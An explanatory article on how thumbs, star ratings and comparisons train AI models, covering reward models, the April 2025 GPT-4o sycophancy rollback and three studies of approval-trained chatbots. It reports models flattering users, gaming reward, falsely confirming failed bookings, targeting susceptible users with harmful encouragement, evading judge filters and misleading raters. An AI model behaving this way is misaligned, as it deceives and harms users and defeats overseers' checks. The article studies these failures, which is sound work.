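# The limits of thumbs, star ratings and written rationales as training signals for AI models

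## How a rating becomes a training signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement a person deliberately gives on an AI model's answer, such as a thumb up or down, a star rating, a choice between two answers, or a written comment. Companies that build chatbots collect these judgements from paid raters, who work through lists of prompts, and from ordinary users, who press a button under an answer. The companies then adjust the model to produce more of what people rated well. Implicit feedback is inferred from what people do while they use an answer, without being asked to judge it.

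A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This trains the model to continue text rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one strong pretrained model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, teaches the model to give a short reply instead. A program can check some of what makes a reply good, such as the result of a sum, but nobody has a formula for tone, relevance or the right amount of detail, so developers ask people for feedback on these.

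### One answer, four judgements

*Bridging the Gap*, a survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), includes an example that can illustrate all the common forms of feedback. A source text says that artificial intelligence could revolutionise industries but that ethical concerns need handling. A model summarises it as "AI can change industries." The comment in the last row of the table comes from the survey; the other rows are illustrations written to match.

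| Form | Judgement on the summary | What the training data hold |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Thumb down | 0 |
| Star rating | 3 stars out of 5 | 3 |
| Pairwise comparison | Worse than a rival summary that mentions ethics | Both summaries, in order of preference |
| Written rationale | "Misses the ethical concerns." | The sentence itself |

Only the written comment identifies the fault. A developer who sees only the thumb or star rating can't tell whether the summary left out a point or was dully written. The comparison helps only if the two summaries differ in little besides that fault.

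### From choices to scores

The standard method for training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score them instead.

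OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT set the pattern for turning ratings into a training signal. According to Lambert, OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, most of them written by people. Raters then compared alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. In the last step, the main model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the main model more likely to produce answers like those that scored highly.

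The raters in this scheme compare answers and never assign a number, so the scores have to come out of the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, provides the link:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. The prediction depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A scores 1 higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If A scores 2 higher, it is about 88%.

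Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Suppose A's score is 1 point higher than B's. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and the correction widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction narrows the gap and is nearly three times as strong (0.73 versus 0.27). When 73 raters out of 100 choose A, the corrections cancel and the gap stays at 1.

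The gap between two answers' scores depends on how raters split, not on how strongly they feel. If every rater prefers one answer because the other has a trivial typo, training keeps widening the gap. If 73 raters mildly like answer A while the other 27 find it harmful, the gap is still 1 in A's favour.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model's score becomes the reward, normally one number for the whole answer. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model being trained drifts from its starting point. They do this because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and enough training on its scores will produce answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

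Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the main model instead of training a separate reward model. An answer's score is how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. It needs the same pairs and makes the same assumption about what a choice means.

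### Thumbs with no rival answer

A user who gives a thumbs up or thumbs down has seen only one answer, so there is no second score to compare with the first. Developers can instead train a model to predict the probability that an answer will get a thumbs up. The label is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the user's actual rating.

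Meta built a system of this kind from the heart emoji in its Meta AI chatbot, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The heart is explicit feedback in the ordinary sense, since a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the emoji, though the researchers call it an implicit signal. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model on up to ten turns of conversation plus the answer. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The zero labels, given to messages without a heart, are somewhat suspect because a delighted user who pressed nothing counts the same as an annoyed one.

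Unpaired labels also make it harder to tell whether the last answer, an earlier one or the user's own good mood caused the reaction. To measure the effect of using unpaired labels, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs with Bradley-Terry, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 samples. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use because each label came from a rater who had seen both answers, and every answer had a label.

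Other methods also skip the reward model. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs up and down. Their method did about as well as DPO on a paired dataset. *UNA* (2024) puts all the numerical forms of feedback on one scale, where a thumbs up becomes a reward of 1, a thumbs down becomes 0, and a graded score falls in between.

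These methods can't use written rationales directly, because a sentence is neither a number nor a ranking. Fernandes and colleagues describe some ways around this. One team asked a model to write several revisions of its answer based on a person's comment, then fine-tuned the model on the revision that best matched the comment. Another trained a dialogue model to predict the comment a person would make.

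### How little one judgement holds

In information-theoretic terms, a thumb or a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, because it has two possible outcomes. A five-star rating carries at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits. The answer being rated may run to several hundred words, and the label does not identify which of them mattered. In pretraining, the model instead receives a correction at every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, draws this comparison for reinforcement learning in general, where a single success-or-failure signal may come at the end of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a training library, recommends smaller add-on modules for reinforcement learning because each attempt yields roughly one bit.

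A binary label carries 1 bit only when both outcomes are equally likely, so real labels usually carry less. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, the average message yields about 0.011 bits, and it takes nearly 90 messages to get one bit. Even 100,000 perfectly balanced comparisons yield only 12.5 kilobytes.

So little data can change a model's whole manner probably because the labels do not have to teach much. A reward model starts out as a language model that already distinguishes polite from curt and relevant from irrelevant, so the comparisons only have to indicate which of these qualities people prefer. The reward model can then score any number of new answers, but those scores add no new information about people's preferences.

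A written comment can carry more information than a rating. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a robotics study, points out that a person who watches two robot movements and picks one gives at most 1 bit. A person who comments on the robot's distance from the stove also reveals which feature they had in mind, out of all those they could have mentioned. However, the reasons people state may not be their real ones.

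The number of bits in a label is also only an upper bound on how much it tells a developer about what they want to know. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates two situations that Bradley-Terry treats as one. Raters may split 50-50 because two answers are about equally good, or because one answer contains a serious error that hardly anyone has time to find. In both cases the labels look like coin tosses, carrying a full bit each, and the reward model learns that the answers are equal. Xing's model multiplies the true difference in quality by an attention factor before it reaches the label. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better then grows with the inverse square of that factor, so halving the attention factor quadruples the number of labels needed.

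Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the second best and C the worst, and C's flaws are obvious beside B but easy to miss beside A. Raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52% and B to C 62%, so the majority is right about every pair. When each pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their total share of wins, which is 1.04 for A and 1.10 for B, so the reward model scores B highest. Xing proves a result of this type and shows that more data of the same kind will not fix it. The proof does not establish how often the reversal happens in practice. However, human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, contain circular patterns beyond chance that no single score per model can reproduce.

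### What the method takes for granted

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that must hold for this arithmetic to mean what developers want it to mean. The person must have a preference about the answer, the rating task must capture that preference, and, where people disagree, pooling their judgements must recover the true signal.

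Researchers have argued mostly about pooling, since disagreement can reflect different values and an average may then represent nobody. Ghafouri and colleagues think two other assumptions come first, that the rater has an opinion and that every rater is answering the same question. A rater who must click something will click even without an opinion, and the dataset records that click like any other. A rater with a firm opinion may be answering a different question from the one intended. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another practical. Asking again would not expose the problem, because each of them would answer the same way every time.

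They do not claim that the assumptions always fail. Where one answer is clearly better, raters probably share an understanding of the task and would stand by their choice. The assumptions are less reliable on contested or unfamiliar matters such as harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a developer has no other way to find out which answer is better.

### Human feedback in current training

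RLHF was the centre of post-training in 2022, but Lambert calls it "just one piece" in the September 2026 version of his book. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers also use language models, called LLM judges, to rate or compare answers in place of people.

Published training recipes show how the balance between preference data and checkable problems has shifted. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. According to Lambert's summary, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model mainly through a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems, and used reward models for general preferences only in the final stage.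 In some newer recipes, such as Nvidia's for Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before a step in which it learns from several teacher models. Lambert's outline of these recipes does not show how much of the reward comes from people.

Meta's paper is unusually specific about how it weighted each signal. Han and colleagues gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness model trained on paid annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to a safety model trained on annotators' labels. Users' hearts got a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. These weights come from one 2025 experiment and may not be what Meta uses now.

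OpenAI has been vaguer. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what its rewards assess: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It mentions a "primary reward signal" without identifying it, gives no weights or quantities of data, and does not specify which rewards come from people, automatic checks or AI graders. It does disclose that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days, had added users' thumbs ratings as a separate reward.

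## ChatGPT's thumbs buttons and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under its answers. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on those buttons and left the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained its mistake in two posts, but outsiders can't check its account because they don't have the training data.

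### The update and its withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

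The thumbs reward was one of several changes in the April update. The changes involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of the training data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single model.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on a reward trained on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.71 and the flattering one 0.76, so training pushes the model towards flattery.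 The flattering answer scores higher whenever the thumbs reward makes up more than a fifth of the total.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts before release, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the evaluations and A/B test looked good, and later called this "the wrong call".

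The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the things such tests measure. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The other two measures offer little protection, because a person who enjoys flattery may also choose it over a plainer answer and use the model more often. The expert testers' job was instead to judge whether the model followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

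OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of the two posts, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumb usually records a reaction to an answer the user has just read. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant has no reason to press thumbs down until the plan fails, and by then they are unlikely to go back and rate the answer.

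### How much of the failure was due to thumbs

OpenAI says that user feedback from the thumbs buttons "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspects that the memory feature contributed. Memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly.

To help find out how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy, OpenAI could retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the sycophancy disappears. Neither post reports such an ablation, so the reward's share of the failure is unknown. A single ablation might not be enough, because the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. Testing every combination of the three named changes would mean training and comparing eight versions. Researchers have trained other models directly for approval,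 which tests the general mechanism but doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed in GPT-4o.

It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs was. The first post describes them as a routine way of teaching models to apply the Model Spec, while the second describes an additional reward, based on thumbs, that the April update introduced. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in training in some other form.

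### Where the 1 to 3% figure comes from

Most ChatGPT users probably give such feedback rarely or never. Researchers often put the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1 to 3%, but the figure is poorly sourced. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study of mouse and eye movements, cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models from users' complaints. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the share themselves, and their sentence giving the figure cites only a May 2024 guide by Tuomas Lounamaa on the blog of Nebuly, which sells analytics for products built on language models.

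The citations go back no further than that guide, and neither paper explains what the figure measured or specifies the products, the number of users or the period. The period matters because far more people will press a button at least once in a year than in a week. Nebuly has also used a lower number. AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), which announces a talk by one of Nebuly's staff, puts the share at less than 1% of users.

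The unit has also changed. *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, gives 1 to 3% of interactions instead of users, which is a very different claim. If every user rated one message in a hundred, 1% of messages would have ratings, but 100% of users would have given one.

Measured rates per message are lower. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looked at thumbs in Cider Chat, an AI coding assistant. Users rated about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%). The rate depends on whether turns or conversations are counted, and neither figure is the share of users who gave ratings. Meta's heart emoji, which takes more effort to give, is rarer, at about 0.1% of messages.

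*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, allows a rough estimate of how often users rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumb. The researchers sampled one conversation in 10,000 between June 2024 and June 2025, and found roughly 60,000 answers that had both a thumb and a further message from the user. ChatGPT's consumer traffic grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day over that year, or something like half a trillion messages in total. One in 10,000 of those is about 50 million, so 60,000 rated answers would be around 0.1%. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out rated answers where the user sent no further message, and the sample may have excluded some users altogether.

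ChatGPT has so many users that even a low rate of feedback yields plenty of data. It had 500 million weekly users at the time of the incident, so if 1% of them pressed a button once a week, OpenAI would collect 5 million ratings a week. At the same rate, a product with a few thousand users would get a few dozen. Asking people more often can bring in more ratings, but Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment as evidence that frequent requests for explicit feedback can make users less satisfied.

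### Who presses the button

More data doesn't solve the problem of self-selection. People decide for themselves whether to rate an answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Wang and colleagues say that people who rate often hold strongly positive or strongly negative opinions. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, a guideline for designers of AI products, lists a 2008 study by Dellarocas and Wood on the same problem, "reporting bias", in the feedback that online traders leave.

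A hypothetical example shows how self-selection can distort ratings. A chatbot has 10,000 users, and 70% of them are satisfied. With the original model, 1% of the satisfied users click, all on thumbs up, and 3% of the dissatisfied users click, all on thumbs down. The company then releases a flattering model that satisfies the same people but gets twice as many of them to click thumbs up.

| | Original model | Flattering model |
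|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of satisfied users who click | 1% | 2% |
| Thumbs up | 70 | 140 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of dissatisfied users who click | 3% | 3% |
| Thumbs down | 90 | 90 |
| Approval (thumbs up as a share of all thumbs) | 44% | 61% |

Measured approval starts far below the true 70% and then rises by 17 percentage points, although nobody is more satisfied than before. A hundred times as many users would give the original model 7,000 thumbs up and 9,000 thumbs down. Its approval would still be 44%, with less random error.

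The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the ratio of one group to the other:

thumbs up / thumbs down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (click rate of satisfied / click rate of dissatisfied)

For the original model this is 7/3 × 1/3 = 7/9, and for the flattering one it is 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9. Doubling the satisfied users' click rate has the same effect on the thumbs as doubling the odds of satisfaction, which would mean a real rise in satisfaction from 70% to about 82%. A developer who sees only the thumbs can't distinguish the two.

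The example assumes that flattery makes contented users click more often, but OpenAI's posts contain no data on this. OpenAI's explanation may point to a different problem. If users favour agreeable answers because flattery pleases them in the moment, approval rises because users are more satisfied, and the flattering model would score higher even in a survey that every user answered. A developer could reduce the first problem by surveying a random sample of users and getting most of them to reply, but this would not reduce the second.

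The ChatGPT evidence also runs against the example's other assumption, that dissatisfied users click more readily. Chatterji and colleagues examined 60,000 rated answers and found that 86% of the thumbs were up. By the formula above, that figure fits a service where 70% of users are satisfied and click 2.6 times as readily as dissatisfied users, but also one where 95% are satisfied and the dissatisfied click about three times as readily. So we can't tell from the thumbs alone whether they overstate or understate users' satisfaction with ChatGPT. The researchers also warn that the sample may not be representative.

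Some people are affected by the chatbot's answers but never use it, so they have no button to press. Those who do use it can only rate one answer at a time with a thumb. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the feedback features in interfaces to language models, considers channels that would support a longer dialogue with the people these systems affect, including about what the systems are for.

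### The case for the thumb down

In its second post, OpenAI still defends thumbs data as "often useful" and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible, since a user gains little by complaining about a good answer.

Chatterji and colleagues offer a partial check on the thumbs. They used a language model to read each user's next message and label the exchange Good, Bad or Unknown, according to whether the user seemed satisfied. Good outnumbered Bad by about 9.5 to 1 after a thumb up, while the two were about equally common after a thumb down. The thumbs carry some information, but if a thumb down usually marked a fault, Bad should have been more common than Good after one.

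The labels are too unreliable to count heavily against OpenAI's claim. Their agreement with human annotators was 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.20. A user may also press thumbs down and then politely rephrase the request, which leaves little sign of annoyance in the text.

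Even if OpenAI is right about thumbs down, its defence covers only the faults that users notice. A student may well press thumbs up when the model lavishly praises a weak essay, and a user may press thumbs down on a correct answer they didn't want to hear. A model trained on both will learn to agree more. Thumbs down can therefore work well as bug reports for staff to investigate and still be risky as an automatic reward in training.

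### What OpenAI said it would change

In the first post, OpenAI said that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and to let more users test models before release. OpenAI didn't explain in the post how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits, an obvious candidate, wouldn't distinguish people who find ChatGPT useful from people who have come to depend on it, and OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the dangers of a sycophantic model.

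OpenAI was more specific about testing in its second post, of 2 May 2025. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. Under that rule, the unease about the April update could have been enough to stop it. OpenAI did not promise in either post to take thumbs out of training.

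By September 2025, Chatterji and colleagues had also used the company's thumbs data to check their automatic labels of user satisfaction. Their paper is about how people use ChatGPT rather than how OpenAI trains it, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still rewarded the model for a thumbs-up.

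## Models trained to win approval: three experiments

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs reward contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Three papers come closer to showing what training for approval does to models in general, because the researchers ran such training and published what changed. Meta used heart reactions from real users of its chatbot. The other two studies, both from 2024, trained small, now outdated models. One used simulated users, and the other used paid raters with a time limit.

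A bad answer can win approval because the person likes it, as with flattery, or because the person can't tell it is bad, as when a chatbot confirms a flight it failed to book. Extra time or better tools may help people find errors, but they do little to stop people from approving answers they enjoy.

### Hearts from Meta's users

Before training anything, Han and colleagues checked which reactions were correlated with users returning. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. Users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that earning more hearts would bring anyone back, because someone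 who already enjoys the chatbot will both press the heart and return.

Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to close a conversation on a friendly note. The reward model trained on hearts gave high scores to warm, encouraging farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom react well to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

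The reward model predicted hearts very well. It scored the answers of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained to win hearts, so the scores could still become unreliable once a model is trained to raise them.

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which differed only in the weight of the heart reward. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so an answer with a high heart score was apparently not checked for helpfulness. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

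| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the 9.7% rise may not be distinguishable from zero.

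Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores matters. If the average gap is typical, an annotator would prefer the original model's answer to the heavily weighted version's about 56% of the time, and to the lightly weighted version's about 52% of the time. The heavy weighting did make the model less helpful, though most users might not notice the difference in a single answer.

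The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the trained models said goodbye more often. The heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

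Han and colleagues list the lightly weighted version as free of visible reward hacking. That seems generous, because its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and in one of their examples it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat.

People can enjoy a warm goodbye without being deceived, so this is mainly a case of people liking an answer for something other than its usefulness. Some of the extra warmth may still have been a real improvement, particularly for people who came for company. The live test can't show whether it was, because the team reported hearts but not whether users returned or got what they came for. To limit the goodbyes, the team suggested counting the heart score only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but had not yet tried this.

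### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

A live test of this kind measures averages, which can hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on user approval and some users approve of answers that harm them. They simulated the users with language models because repeatedly deploying the chatbot to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

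Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and in most settings the same model also played the user. After each exchange, the simulated user rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that needs no paired answers, and then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. The conversations started from about 128,000 opening situations written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell into four groups:

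- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. One simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicines from her workplace, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.
- In conversations where users were unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
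- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

The therapy users liked bad advice, while the booking users would have objected if they had known the truth. The models learned to exploit both weaknesses within a few rounds of training.

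At first every simulated user was susceptible, which is least believable in the therapy setting, where many real people would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users reward sound advice and only a few reward encouragement. In an example with invented numbers, 98 of 100 users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the two susceptible users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9, so a model might treat the two groups differently.

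| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only the two susceptible users | 8.02 |

A chatbot earns the highest reward by singling out the two susceptible users, if something in the conversation identifies them. The average rises by only 0.1, so a developer watching it would hardly notice the change.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving other users appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users from a profile supplied with each conversation, which described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

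A profile that describes a user as gullible makes susceptible users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues, this time with half the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible profiles. In another, the two groups began with identical messages and differed only in how they reacted later. The chatbot then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Because the reward depends on who is asking, training makes the answer depend on it too, as it would in harmless personalisation, and this doesn't require any intention to prey on the vulnerable.

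In a real product, users choose whether to leave ratings, which could increase the minority's influence. If 2% of users were susceptible and rated five times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 9% of the ratings.

### Remedies that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour did not fall much. But the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on them could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

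The tests often missed the harmful behavior even without the added safety data. Training on susceptible users often didn't change the scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model. A general test contains few or none of the cues that trigger the harmful answers. To find those answers, a developer would have to examine conversations like the ones used in training, which outside evaluators usually can't obtain.

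The other main remedy used an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a low threshold for removal. They also tried keeping the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no variant worked best in every case.

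In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by suggesting that the weather in New York might be unpleasant. Such a suggestion is harder for a judge to catch than a false statement. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised and removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that were left.

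Having the model write out its reasoning before it answered didn't help much either. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even though the researchers had not used written reasoning during training. It also often wrote plans to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, which a monitor might have caught. But Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

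### How far simulated users stand in for real ones

The simulation shows that a safety-trained model can learn to target susceptible users without anyone designing it to. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small Llama model. But Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful encouragement, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many real people would do the same, or how consistently.

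Several features of the experiments made harmful behaviour easier to learn than it would be in a product. The simulated users rated every answer, while real users rate very few. Except in the tests with safety data and filters, these ratings were the only reward, whereas Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The booking tool always failed, and in the conversations about risky choices, users who went ahead always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. This is a fair defence of the warning, but it also means that their percentages can't be used as estimates for ChatGPT.

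The simulation may also have understated the danger in some ways. Its conversations lasted one or two turns, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable. A companion chatbot may talk to the same person for months and remember what they said. Better training methods would presumably produce models that are better at finding whatever earns approval.

Unlike the simulation, Meta's test had real users. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by how people used the chatbot, not by type of user, so the published figures can't show whether a small group received worse advice than everyone else.

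### Raters who missed the errors

Even raters who try to judge correctly can reward a bad answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters made that mistake before and after a model went through RLHF.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Other readers, working without a time limit, had already established the correct option. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The correct answer came from a prepared set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

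The raters were qualified and careful. The team hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. It had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest prepared tests. This imitated the raters, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot.

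| | Reading, reward from verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
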